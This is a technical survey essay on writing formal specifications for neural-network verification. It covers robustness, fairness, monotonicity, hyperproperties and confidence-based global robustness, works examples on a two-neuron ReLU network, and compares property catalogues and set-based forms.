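# Surveys and reference frameworks for specifying properties of neural networks for formal verification

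## What it means to specify and verify a property of a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network uses mathematical proof to determine whether the network behaves as required on every input in some set. It grew out of program verification, which uses the same kind of proof to show that hand-written code does what its programmers intended. It requires a *property*, a mathematical statement that is either true or false of the network, and a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field's main priority so far has been efficient verifiers. Properties have had less attention, although a verifier can only check the property it is given.

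### The network as a function

For verification, a trained network is a function f that takes one vector of numbers and returns another. An image classifier, for example, takes a list of pixel intensities and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. The function f is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual nonlinear function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Verification starts after training, when f no longer changes.

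### From a property to a query

A property usually has two halves. The *precondition* P describes the inputs under consideration, and the *postcondition* Q describes what the outputs must then look like. The network has the property if

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

that is, if every input that satisfies P leads to an output that satisfies Q. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put the same thing in terms of sets: whenever x lies in an input set, f(x) must lie in an output set.

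In practice verifiers turn the statement around and look for an exception. An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side false, so the property is false exactly when some input satisfies

P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)).

An input that violates the property is a *counterexample*, and the question of whether one exists is the *query*. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property, because any formula is true under every assignment of values exactly when its negation is true under none (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*).

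The two possible answers take their names from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. *Sat*, for satisfiable, means that such values exist. Here those values are a counterexample, so the property is false. *Unsat* means that there are none, so the property holds.

This convention is now fairly settled. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), a report on the yearly contest between verifiers, labels its problems this way. Under the current rules, given in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, every specification (a property written in a particular language or file format) likewise defines a counterexample. The meaning of the letter Q varies more between papers. In *MUC-G4* (2025), Q is the desired behaviour,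 and the query contains ¬Q. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), Q is already the negation of the desired behaviour, and the query is "P(x) and Q(f(x))". Anyone copying a formula from a paper therefore has to check what Q means there.

VNN-LIB, the standard text format for queries, can only be used to check whether an input exists that meets given constraints, so the person who writes the specification must negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. This is easy to get wrong. If the writer forgets to negate, the verifier returns sat and a "counterexample" that in fact satisfies the property. If the writer swaps a lower and an upper bound, so that no input can meet the precondition, the verifier returns unsat whatever the network computes, and the property holds only because it covers no inputs. Negation also turns a postcondition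 whose parts are joined by "and" into one whose parts are joined by "or". For example, "class 1 scores higher than every other class" becomes "class 2 scores at least as high as class 1, or class 3 does, or class 4 does", and so on.

### Local robustness, worked on two neurons

Albarghouthi calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. Its basic local form requires that, for a given input x0 with known class c and a radius ε, every input x within ε of x0 also gets class c. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), the precondition is that each coordinate of x differs from that of x0 by at most ε. Liu and colleagues write the postcondition as the score of class c being strictly greater than every other score. Among the many variants, one used by Cordeiro and colleagues limits how far the output vector may move instead of fixing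 the class.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the definition works. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y1 = h1, y2 = h2.

The network predicts class 1 when y1 exceeds y2. At least one of the two neurons is always zero, and y1 − y2 always equals x1 − x2, so the network predicts class 1 when x1 exceeds x2. At the starting point (0.8, 0.2), the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which gives class 1 with a margin of 0.6.

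With a radius of 0.1 per coordinate, x1 is at least 0.7 and x2 is at most 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The query is whether any input with x1 between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3 gives y1 ≤ y2. No such input exists, so the answer is unsat, and the single subtraction above proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

For a general radius r, the smallest margin is 0.6 − 2r, at the corner of the square where x1 is lowest and x2 is highest. At radius 0.4 this margin is negative, so counterexamples exist and the answer to the query is sat. One counterexample is (0.45, 0.55), which differs from the starting point by 0.35 in each coordinate. Its outputs are 0 and 0.1, so the network puts it in class 2.

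At radius 0.3, the worst corner is (0.5, 0.5), where both outputs are zero, so whether the property holds depends on whether the inequality is strict. With the strict version, y1 > y2, the tie is a counterexample. Liu and colleagues use this version, as do Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, only require the original class to have the maximal score, which a tie satisfies, so the property holds under their definition. The lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, contain both readings. Their classifier puts a tied input in the lowest-numbered class, here class 1, so the property would hold. However, their robustness formula compares the whole set of top-scoring classes, and the property fails because {1, 2} is not the same set as {1}. Albarghouthi assumes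 that ties do not occur. None of these choices is a mistake, but a reader cannot tell from the word "robust" alone which one a proof relied on.

Exact ties are rare in large networks, but near-ties cause practical problems because computers round. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the constraints can turn an unsat query into a sat one. Two verifiers could then give opposite answers and both count as correct. The two-neuron network at radius 0.3 with the non-strict inequality is an example, because widening the square slightly lets in points where y2 is larger. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its outputs miss by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier keeps its points, but the organisers do not use that result to penalise a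 competitor that answered unsat.

### Proofs, tests, and the terms "sound" and "complete"

The familiar alternative to proof is to run the network on many inputs and look at the results. A test checks a single input vector (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), whereas a proof covers every input in the region. For the two-neuron network at radius 0.31, the inputs that break the property fill a triangle in one corner of the square, about one part in 1,900 of its area. A thousand random samples would all miss that triangle about 60% of the time. This network has only two inputs, whereas a small image of a handwritten digit has 784.

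A directed search does much better than random sampling. Adversarial attacks, which use the network's gradients to push an input towards a wrong answer, would find that corner at once. But they can still miss counterexamples. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen points while withstanding attacks everywhere else, then discarded every case in which a stronger attack could find the planted point. This left 206 problems in which the property is false but the attacks find no counterexample.

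A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. An "unsat" result is a proof only if the verifier is sound. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Szász and colleagues note that a mere search for adversarial examples, set to report "true" whenever it finds nothing, counts as complete because it passes every true property. Such a search is not sound, since it also passes some false properties.

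Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute, and return "unknown" when the larger set is too loose to decide whether the property holds. In the two-neuron network at radius 0.4, y1 ranges from 0 to 1.4 and y2 from 0 to 0.2. The sum y1 + y2 is always below 1.5, because one of the two outputs is always zero and the sum never exceeds 1.4. A verifier that keeps only the two separate ranges can only bound the sum by 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, so it returns "unknown". Splitting the input square along the line x1 = x2 and analyzing each piece separately proves the property, and complete verifiers work by repeated splitting of this kind. However, verifying robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that a complete verifier's running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

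Even when a verification algorithm is sound, its implementation may not be. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also note that at VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported every property in one benchmark as verified, a result later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones, and Szász and colleagues prove that a guarantee about the former need not hold for the latter. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) address this by having query writers state explicitly that the verifier may reason over real numbers, at the risk of an unsound result.

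### Why a learned function comes without a specification

Ordinary software usually starts from some statement of what it should do. Albarghouthi's example is Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small routine computes the factorial of its input. The factorial already had a mathematical definition, so Turing only had to show that the code matches it. A learned function starts from examples instead. Nobody can write down mathematically which arrays of pixels show a cat, and Bollig remarks that if we could, we would probably not need the network. Geng and colleagues say more generally that writing a proper specification over the input space is no easier than programming the task directly.

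One exception is a small ReLU network, given by Bollig, that computes the maximum of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. Its full specification takes one line, but finding a maximum doesn't require machine learning. A more useful exception is a controller whose designers know some things it must never do. The engineers behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, formulated nine properties for its networks, one of which forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Such properties rule out particular mistakes without defining the right answer in every situation.

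Where no such knowledge is available, one can still specify local robustness, which requires only a data point and a radius. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes research on verification as largely concentrated on this kind of property. Cordeiro and colleagues stress that it covers inputs that appear in no dataset, so a network cannot learn it from examples alone. But those inputs may not include the ones the network meets in use. Geng and colleagues call the approach "data as specification" and tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The neighbourhoods of training images that could possibly be verified contained none of the test images. This is because a verifiable neighbourhood cannot extend past an adversarial example, and a test image can lie much further than that from its nearest training image. A network could therefore pass every one of these checks without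 anything being proved about how it handles a new handwritten digit. A better verification algorithm would not help, because the property itself covers too few inputs. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think specification is harder than verification, because the hard part is asking the right questions.

Guidance on specifying properties of neural networks is spread across several kinds of source. Property catalogues classify the requirements people have placed on networks. Surveys of verification algorithms define the properties those algorithms can handle, while surveys of robustness and trustworthiness collect competing definitions of the same concept. Textbooks and lecture notes teach how to translate an informal requirement into a logical formula, and formats and specification languages define how to write that formula as input to a verifier. Benchmark collections contain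 properties that people have already written and run. Certification documents describe what an assessor will want to see about a whole system, and an engineer still has to derive a statement about the network from them.

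## Catalogues of property types

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) lists properties that researchers have required of neural networks, which gives a starting point to someone who has a network and a verifier but no property to check. The list draws on papers about designing, attacking and verifying networks, including some that left the properties implicit. It classifies the properties by meaning, and also by whether a single run of the network can reveal a violation.

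### Four uses of a network

The list starts from what networks are used for, because each use brings different requirements. In perception, the network recognises things for a larger system. An emergency braking system, for example, passes camera images to a network, and a controller brakes for the obstacles the network detects. In end-to-end control, the network turns sensor readings directly into actions, as in an experimental self-driving system from Nvidia. Both work in a closed loop, since braking or steering changes what the sensors pick up next. A network that approves or rejects loan applications makes open-loop decisions and is the whole system. Finally, a network can learn a program, such as one that sorts numbers.

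How much anyone can specify depends largely on what the network is used for. A learned sorting program has the same complete specification as a hand-written one. A network that assesses loan applications has no complete specification, but people can still require it to treat applicants consistently. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard or impossible to formally specify the task of a car's perception network, although the requirement on the whole car is simple.

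### Ten kinds of property

For the braking system, that requirement is

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

G means "at all times", so whenever the autonomous vehicle (AV) moves, it must stay more than Δ from every obstacle. The formula is written in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. It is a *system-level* property, and the network does not appear in it. The same group had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from such rules, but they describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

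*Input-output relations* have the form

∀x, y. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y),

where y is the network's output for x. Here the postcondition Q may mention the input as well as the output. A sorting network needs this, because its output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as its input. Much published work uses the narrower form P(x) ⇒ Q(y), with P and Q restricted to simple geometric regions. The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead fits that form.

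*Temporal* properties apply to networks with memory and to agents that act repeatedly. For example, a property might require an alarm, once raised, to stay on until an operator resets it. The survey gives no formula for these properties but recommends temporal logic.

*Robustness* has the most formulas. One version looks for the smallest harmful perturbation δ of a fixed input x:

minimise μ(δ) subject to δ ∈ Δ and f(x + δ) ∈ T(x).

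Here μ measures the size of the perturbation, Δ now stands for the set of allowed perturbations, and T(x) contains the outputs an attacker wants, for example every label except the correct one. Fixing a bound β turns this into a property that is true or false:

[μ(δ) < β ∧ δ ∈ Δ] ⇒ f(x + δ) ∉ T(x).

For example, no change smaller than 0.1 per pixel makes the network misread this particular stop sign. For global robustness the survey offers two formulas:

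∀x. ∀δ. [μ(δ) < β ∧ δ ∈ Δ] ⇒ f(x + δ) ∉ T(x)

∀x1, x2. [μ(x1 − x2) < β ∧ (x1 − x2) ∈ Δ] ⇒ f(x1) ≈ f(x2)

It presents the formula with x1 and x2 as an alternative to the one with δ, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose T(x) contains every label except the correct one. The δ formula then requires the network to output the correct label on every input, because δ can be zero. This assumes that every input has a correct label, even random noise. The formula with x1 and x2 only requires consistency, so a network that outputs "cat" for every input satisfies it.

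There is also an averaged version, the expected value of the worst loss that a perturbation can cause:

E over (x, y) ~ D of [max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(w, (x + δ, y))],

where D is the distribution of the data, w the network's weights and ℓ the loss. This is a number to make small during training. It becomes a property only when someone adds a limit that it must not exceed.

*Semantic invariance* divides the inputs into equivalence classes X1, X2, X3 and so on, and requires

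f(x) = f(x′) for all x, x′ in the same class Xi.

A car detector, for instance, should give the same answer when the car moves or changes size in the picture. Calling such pictures "equivalent" requires care because equivalence is transitive. If shifting an image by one pixel always gives an equivalent image, then so does shifting it by a thousand pixels, even if the car is then out of the frame.

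*Monotonicity* requires outputs to follow an order on the inputs:

∀x1, x2. x1 ⪯ x2 ⇒ f(x1) ⪯ f(x2).

If a loan network approves one applicant, it should also approve another who earns more and is otherwise identical. The ordering of applicants must include the "otherwise identical" condition, because ordering them by income alone would also require the network to approve a higher earner with enormous debts.

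*Fairness* appears in the survey only in words. Individual fairness, the demand that similar people get similar outcomes, has the same formula as global robustness with a different measure of similarity. Demographic parity compares groups. For a sensitive attribute s, such as gender, with values a and b, one can write it as

Pr[f(x) = y | s = a] = Pr[f(x) = y | s = b] for every output y.

Counterfactual fairness requires f(x) = f(x′), where x′ is the input the same person would have had with a different value of s. Working out x′ takes a causal model, because a person's income might also have been different. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give a definition that avoids both probabilities and causal models. They split each input into sensitive attributes xs and other attributes xn, and require

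∀x, x′. ‖xn − x′n‖ ≤ ε ∧ xs ≠ x′s ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Under the paper's fairness definition, two loan applicants who differ in gender and hardly at all in anything else must get the same decision. A refined version later in the paper uses a formula that requires every sensitive attribute to differ. If gender and ethnicity are both marked as sensitive, the formula therefore doesn't cover two applicants who differ only in gender. The experiments avoid this problem because they vary one attribute at a time, but anyone copying the formula should change it.

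The other three kinds have no formula. *Distributional assumptions* describe the inputs a guarantee depends on, such as all images showing roads in daylight. *Coverage* criteria describe a good set of tests, such as one that activates every neuron at least once, though Seshia and colleagues thought it unclear which criteria matter. *Properties of the learning algorithm* concern the training software, for example that it computes gradients correctly. A verifier can check the trained network against only six of the ten kinds, because these three and the system-level properties describe other things.

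### Semantic robustness

Adversarial attacks change pixels, and not every misclassification matters to the car. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose measuring similarity between scenes instead of images. A scene s is a list of facts, such as where the pedestrians stand and how the road bends, and a rendering procedure R turns it into an image x = R(s). Semantic robustness then requires

∀s, s′, x, x′. [s ≈ s′ ∧ R(s) = x ∧ R(s′) = x′] ⇒ f(x) ≈ f(x′).

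Moving a pedestrian ten centimetres to the left should not change what the network detects. One advantage of the formula over pixel-based definitions is that it ignores images that no scene could produce. But nobody can prove the formula until R is defined mathematically, and the proposal leaves R and both similarity relations undefined. The proposal describes the early work in this direction as very preliminary.

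### One run or several

The other classification comes from the theory of program verification. A *trace* is the record of one run, here an input together with its output. A trace property is one that a single trace can violate, while a hyperproperty is one that can only be judged from two or more traces together. Local robustness is a trace property even though it mentions two inputs, because the network's output at the fixed input is a constant that can be computed beforehand.

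| Kind of property | What reveals a violation | Class, according to Seshia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | one drive in which the car gets too close | trace property (some security policies are hyperproperties) |
| Robustness, one fixed input | one perturbed input with a wrong answer | trace property |
| Robustness, all inputs | two nearby inputs with different answers | hyperproperty |
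| Input-output relation | one input whose output breaks Q | trace property |
| Semantic invariance | two equivalent inputs with different answers | hyperproperty |
| Monotonicity | two inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order | hyperproperty |
| Fairness | different outcome rates for two groups | probabilistic hyperproperty |
| Distributional assumption | a collection of inputs | hyperproperty |
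| Coverage | one run for one neuron, or totals over a test set | either |
| Temporal | one sequence of inputs and outputs | trace property |
| Learning algorithm | one run of the training software | trace property |

Two of these placements are too coarse. The global robustness formula with T(x) and correct labels is a trace property, since one wrong answer near a labelled input violates it. Individual fairness involves no probabilities and can be refuted by two runs, as the definition from Athavale and colleagues (2024) shows, whereas demographic parity needs probabilities and cannot be refuted by any fixed number of runs.

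### Running two copies side by side

Seshia and colleagues add that the hyperproperties of networks that compare pairs of runs are "in theory" not much harder to verify than ordinary properties. The reason is a construction called self-composition. It places two copies of the network f next to each other, each with its own inputs, and treats them as a single network:

F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′)).

Each weight matrix of F contains the corresponding matrix of f twice along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the copies do not affect each other. A statement about two runs of f then becomes a statement about one run of F, which an ordinary verifier can check.

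For the two-neuron network of the previous section, F has four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The query for global robustness at ε = 0.01 asks for values with

|x1 − x1′| ≤ 0.01, |x2 − x2′| ≤ 0.01, y1 > y2 and y1′ < y2′.

The answer is sat. The inputs (0.505, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.505) are close enough, and the network puts the first in class 1 and the second in class 2.

The closeness condition links the two copies, so a query that only gives each input its own interval cannot express it. One workaround is to use x and the difference d = x′ − x as the inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, show that with an encoding of this type, a verifier can return a counterexample outside the range of legal inputs. If x runs from 0 to 1 and d from −0.1 to 0.1, then x′ = x + d runs from −0.1 to 1.1.

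The claim holds in theory, because F is only twice the size of f and the question is of the same type, but in practice checking F takes much more than twice the work. Each ReLU neuron has two cases, so 20 neurons have about a million combinations and 40 have about a trillion, and a complete verifier may have to check them all in the worst case. A global query also lets x range over the whole input space, while a local one covers only a small box in which many neurons never switch. More classes add work too, since ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of different answers to rule out.

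Incomplete verifiers also tend to lose the connection between the copies. The 2026 paper illustrates this with two copies of a small network that receive identical inputs, so their outputs cannot differ. A standard method approximates one neuron separately in each copy and can only show that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Teuber and colleagues had earlier developed a technique for checking whether two networks are equivalent. It tracks the difference through the layers and gives exactly 0. The 2026 paper extends that technique to copies of one network that receive different inputs.

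In 2026, Athavale and colleagues estimated that local verifiers can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier global verifiers could handle only tens. No network in the 2024 experiments had more than 50 neurons, and one fairness query still took 171 minutes. The phrase "not much harder" therefore describes the form of the problem accurately but is misleading about the effort needed to solve it.

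### Why global robustness fails when taken literally

If f(x1) ≈ f(x2) means "same class", global robustness is false for every classifier that has continuous inputs and gives more than one answer. On a straight line from an input in class 1 to an input in class 2, divided into steps shorter than ε, the answer must change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step violate the property. Both Athavale papers make the same point with decision boundaries, which always have inputs of different classes arbitrarily close together on either side. A sat answer to this query therefore doesn't indicate whether the network is good.

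In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) extend the claim to every "non-trivial" perturbation, including covering part of an image with a black square. Whether the claim holds for these perturbations depends on which one is used. If the square always covers the same corner, a classifier that ignores that corner satisfies the literal property and can still tell digits apart. The argument behind the claim requires perturbations that lead step by step from any input to any other, as small changes to every pixel do.

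One solution is to compare scores instead of classes. In the two-neuron network, no output changes by more than 2ε when each input changes by at most ε, so global robustness holds if ≈ means "differs by at most 2ε". Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that such a limit does not determine whether the classification changes, which is what a classifier's user wants to know. Another solution is to use inputs with gaps between them. Earlier fairness verifiers divided the input space by categories such as gender or job type and only compared inputs within the same part. According to Athavale and colleagues (2024), this does not allow for classes that differ only in continuous attributes.

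The fairness formula has the same weakness when ε is positive and the attributes are continuous. One can repeat the walk and flip the sensitive attribute at every step, so again only a network that gives every input the same answer satisfies the formula. With ε = 0, any network that ignores the sensitive attribute satisfies it.

### Exempting low-confidence inputs

The repair in the 2024 Athavale paper is to require robustness only where the network is confident. Classifiers usually turn their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using a function called softmax, and the largest of these numbers is the confidence, conf(f(x)). For a threshold κ, the property is

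∀x, x′. cond(x, x′, ε) ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)),

where cond says either that the two inputs are close, for robustness, or that they differ in a sensitive attribute and hardly in anything else, for fairness. Near a decision boundary confidence should be low, so the pairs that made the literal property fail no longer count.

In the two-neuron network, a confidence above 0.6 means the scores differ by more than ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Changing each input by at most ε changes this margin by at most 2ε. With κ = 0.6, the property therefore holds for ε up to about 0.20 and fails for larger ε.

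Softmax limits which networks the method works for. The verifiers available at the time could not handle it, so Athavale and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a piecewise-linear approximation and proved a bound on the error. The error is negligible for two classes, about 0.17 for three and, by their formula, about 0.33 for five. To certify a three-class network at confidence 0.9, they would have to prove the property at about 0.73, which is a stronger claim and may be false. They describe the method as limited to networks with two to five outputs.

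They tested it on four small networks trained on tables of personal data. Three of them, which predict income, bar exam results and reoffending, were globally robust above a confidence of 0.5, and the proofs took 50 seconds or less. The fourth, which predicts credit risk, had counterexamples below 0.7 and was robust above 0.75, a threshold that a binary search found in 45 seconds.

The credit result held at every distance tested, up to 1.0, which is somewhat suspicious. Once ε spans the whole input range, the property compares every pair of inputs, so a network that predicts both classes can pass only if its confidence never exceeds the threshold. The paper warns that requiring high confidence can make an unconfident network "vacuously safe", and treats this as a problem of calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

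For example, the two-neuron network's confidence never exceeds 0.73 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so with κ = 0.75 the property covers no inputs and holds for every ε. Multiplying both outputs by 10 raises the network's confidence without changing its predictions, and the property then fails at ε = 0.1. The effect of a confidence threshold depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the decisions, so the same κ can mean different things for two networks.

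Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid softmax by defining confidence as the gap between the top score and the next one. For a given class and perturbation, their program VHAGaR computes the lowest confidence δ at which the network is robust, or lower and upper bounds on δ if it runs out of time. Besides small changes to every pixel, it handles brightness, contrast, rotation, shifts, and black or altered patches. Users can also choose to forbid only certain mistakes, for example by allowing the network to confuse a dog with a cat but not with a truck.

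Their six networks classified images and had between 20 and 2,077 neurons. With three hours per problem, the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 1.9% of the highest confidence the network can reach. Marabou, which they adapted to the same task, left an average gap of 154.7%. Many of its upper bounds were above 100%, so they guaranteed nothing, because no input can produce confidence that high.

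VHAGaR computes tight bounds, but the resulting guarantees do not always cover real images. For the largest digit network and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the robustness threshold is 25% of the maximum confidence, and the most confident images in the dataset reach 42%, so the guarantee covers some of them. For a 100-neuron network and changes of up to 0.1, the threshold is about 80%, while the most confident images reach 73%, so on average over the classes the guarantee covers no image in the dataset. When the image is shifted by one to three pixels, the threshold exceeds 90% in every network tested. This may be partly because the property covers every possible array of pixels, including noise, and a single confidently misread noise pattern is enough to raise the threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would restrict the property to meaningful images if anyone could define such images formally.

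A second query can at least expose an empty guarantee by checking whether any valid input has a confidence above κ. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) includes this check, along with a search for the lowest threshold at which networks built from logic gates are globally robust on the Adult income data. For the larger perturbations tested, no valid input reached the threshold the search found. Without the check, these results would have looked the strongest because they cover the largest perturbations.

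### Later results

The 2026 Athavale paper weakens the property again. The 2024 version forbids a confident "dog" from becoming an unconfident "cat". The new, symmetric version only forbids two nearby inputs from getting different answers when both answers are confident:

∀x, x′. |x − x′| ≤ ε ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ ∧ conf(f(x′)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

In the two-neuron network with κ = 0.6, this raises the tolerable ε from about 0.20 to about 0.41. The weaker property makes sense if the surrounding system rejects unconfident answers or passes them to a person. If the system acts on every answer, an unconfident "cat" is as harmful as a confident one, so the user needs the 2024 version.

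Their program, TwoSafe, proved the 2024 property for a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLU neurons that recognises human activities from sensor data. The proof took 1.4 seconds at ε = 0.001 and κ = 0.6. At ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9, the same property was still undecided after two hours, while the symmetric one took 11 seconds. On an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and ε = 0.001, checking the 2024 property took 182 seconds at κ = 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at κ = 0.7, and timed out at κ = 0.6. Lowering the threshold κ makes verification harder because fewer inputs are exempt.

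The ACAS Xu results are "global" only within a box of inputs, where three of the five inputs are confined to bands 0.05 to 0.08 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. TwoSafe also searches for inputs that reach the threshold and found some for every network except this one, so these proofs may hold only because no such inputs exist. The paper acknowledges this and includes the results because the benchmark is so widely used. Its claim that its networks are ten times larger than earlier techniques could handle is true of techniques based on softmax confidence, but VHAGaR, using score gaps, had handled 2,077 neurons two years before.

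Another repair is to check each answer instead of the whole network. A classifier of this kind, called a globally robust network, declines to answer whenever the gap between its top two scores is too small to rule out a change of class within ε. The required gap is calculated from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outputs can change with the inputs. For the two-neuron network, the required gap would be 2ε. If the guarantee were empty, the user would notice, because the network would never answer. The guarantee does depend on the code that checks the answers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier implementations certified answers wrongly in ways attackers could exploit, partly because they estimated the Lipschitz constant with an approximation that could be too low. The paper presents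 a replacement certifier with a machine-checked proof of its code.

### A division into three

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties into three groups. Geometric properties depend only on distances between data points. They include local robustness and local equivalence, which requires two networks to give similar outputs on the same inputs near a data point. Hyper-properties, as they use the term, give guarantees for any input, not just inputs near the data. Their examples are global robustness, global equivalence and the confidence-based version. Domain-specific properties, such as the nine rules for ACAS Xu, rely on what the inputs mean.

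This definition of "hyper-property" is based on how much of the input space a property covers. The definition in program verification, which Seshia and colleagues follow, is based on how many runs are needed to show a violation. Global robustness meets both definitions, but some properties meet only one. A requirement that a network's confidence exceed some threshold on every input covers the whole space, but a single run can violate it. Local equivalence covers only a small region but compares two runs, one of each network. The number of runs determines whether a verifier needs a second copy of the network, and the region determines how hard the search will be, so it helps to settle the two separately when writing a specification.

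The groups also overlap. Monotonicity in income is domain-specific because it depends on what income means, but it also compares pairs of applicants across the whole input space. Demographic parity and temporal properties have no obvious place in any of the three groups. The division does include equivalence between two networks, which matters to anyone who compresses or retrains a network and is missing from the ten kinds in the 2018 survey.

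Of the two catalogues, the 2018 survey is the better source of ideas. It has formulas for four of the six kinds of property that concern the network alone, or five if its general advice to use temporal logic counts as a formula. But it comes with no tool or file format, and readers must define the similarity relations, the orders and the rendering procedure themselves. It appeared two years before the first VNN-COMP and has no measurements. Its formula for global robustness allows ≈ to mean "same class", but it includes no warning that the property fails under that reading. Cordeiro and colleagues are closer to current tools, but they give a formula only for local robustness and refer readers to the competition reports for worked examples. They also note that the version of VNN-LIB they describe could not express properties of two runs without special tooling, so users had to build the two-copy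 network before writing the query.

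## Surveys of verification algorithms: properties as sets

Before anyone can check a property from a catalogue, they have to write it in a form that a verifier accepts. Surveys of verification algorithms are the best place to learn what those forms are. Liu and colleagues describe 18 methods in one notation and list the kinds of property each method takes. Their survey, which Liu and colleagues also published as a monograph in the series *Foundations and Trends in Optimization*, writes every property as

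x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

where the set X takes the place of the precondition and the set Y that of the postcondition. Whether a given method can check the property depends on the shapes of the two regions.

### Shapes and what they express

Liu and colleagues assume that X is a polytope and that Y is either a polytope or everything outside one. They define a polytope as the region where several linear inequalities all hold, so it has flat sides and no dents.

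| Shape | Definition | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | one inequality, c·x ≤ d | class 2 scores no higher than class 1 |
| Box (hyperrectangle) | a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate | every pixel stays within 0.1 of its original value |
| Polytope given by inequalities | Cx ≤ d | class 1 scores at least as high as every other class |
| Polytope given by corners | all weighted averages of v1, …, vk | every blend of three given images |
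| Zonotope | c + α1r1 + … + αlrl, each α between −1 and 1 | the whole image becomes brighter or darker by the same amount |
| Star set | the same sum, with the α's confined to a polytope | brightness and contrast both change, but not both by the maximum |
| Complement of a polytope | at least one of the inequalities fails | class 1 is not the top class |

Changes in brightness show why the shape of the set matters. If all pixels change by the same amount, the possible images form a line segment. The smallest box around that segment also contains images in which one pixel gets lighter while its neighbour gets darker. A network can therefore be robust to every change in brightness and still fail the property written with the box. If a verifier accepts only boxes, the user can put a linear layer that computes x = c + αr in front of the network and treat the single number α as the input. The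 encoding of two runs as x and a difference d, described in the previous section, uses the same method.

Curved regions, such as all images within a given Euclidean distance of x0, are not polytopes. Liu and colleagues note that a finite set of polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded region as accurately as required, and conclude that their form extends easily to arbitrary shapes. This is harder than they suggest for images, because a close fit to a ball in 784 dimensions needs an enormous number of flat sides. A proof about the approximation also carries over to the original property only if the input polytopes cover all of X and the output polytopes stay inside Y.

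### "Class 1 always wins"

Suppose a network has three classes and the property is that class 1 always scores highest. The acceptable outputs are the intersection of two half-spaces, y1 > y2 and y1 > y3. The violations satisfy y1 ≤ y2 or y1 ≤ y3, so they form a union of two half-spaces. This union is not a polytope because it is not convex. The scores (0, 1, −9) and (0, −9, 1) both violate the property, but their midpoint, (0, −4, −4), satisfies it.

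For the opposite property, "class 1 never has the highest score", the acceptable outputs form a union and the violations form a polytope. The ACAS Xu rule that forbids "clear of conflict" is of this type, although those networks select the advisory with the lowest score. The form a method accepts depends on how it works, and Liu and colleagues distinguish three basic approaches.

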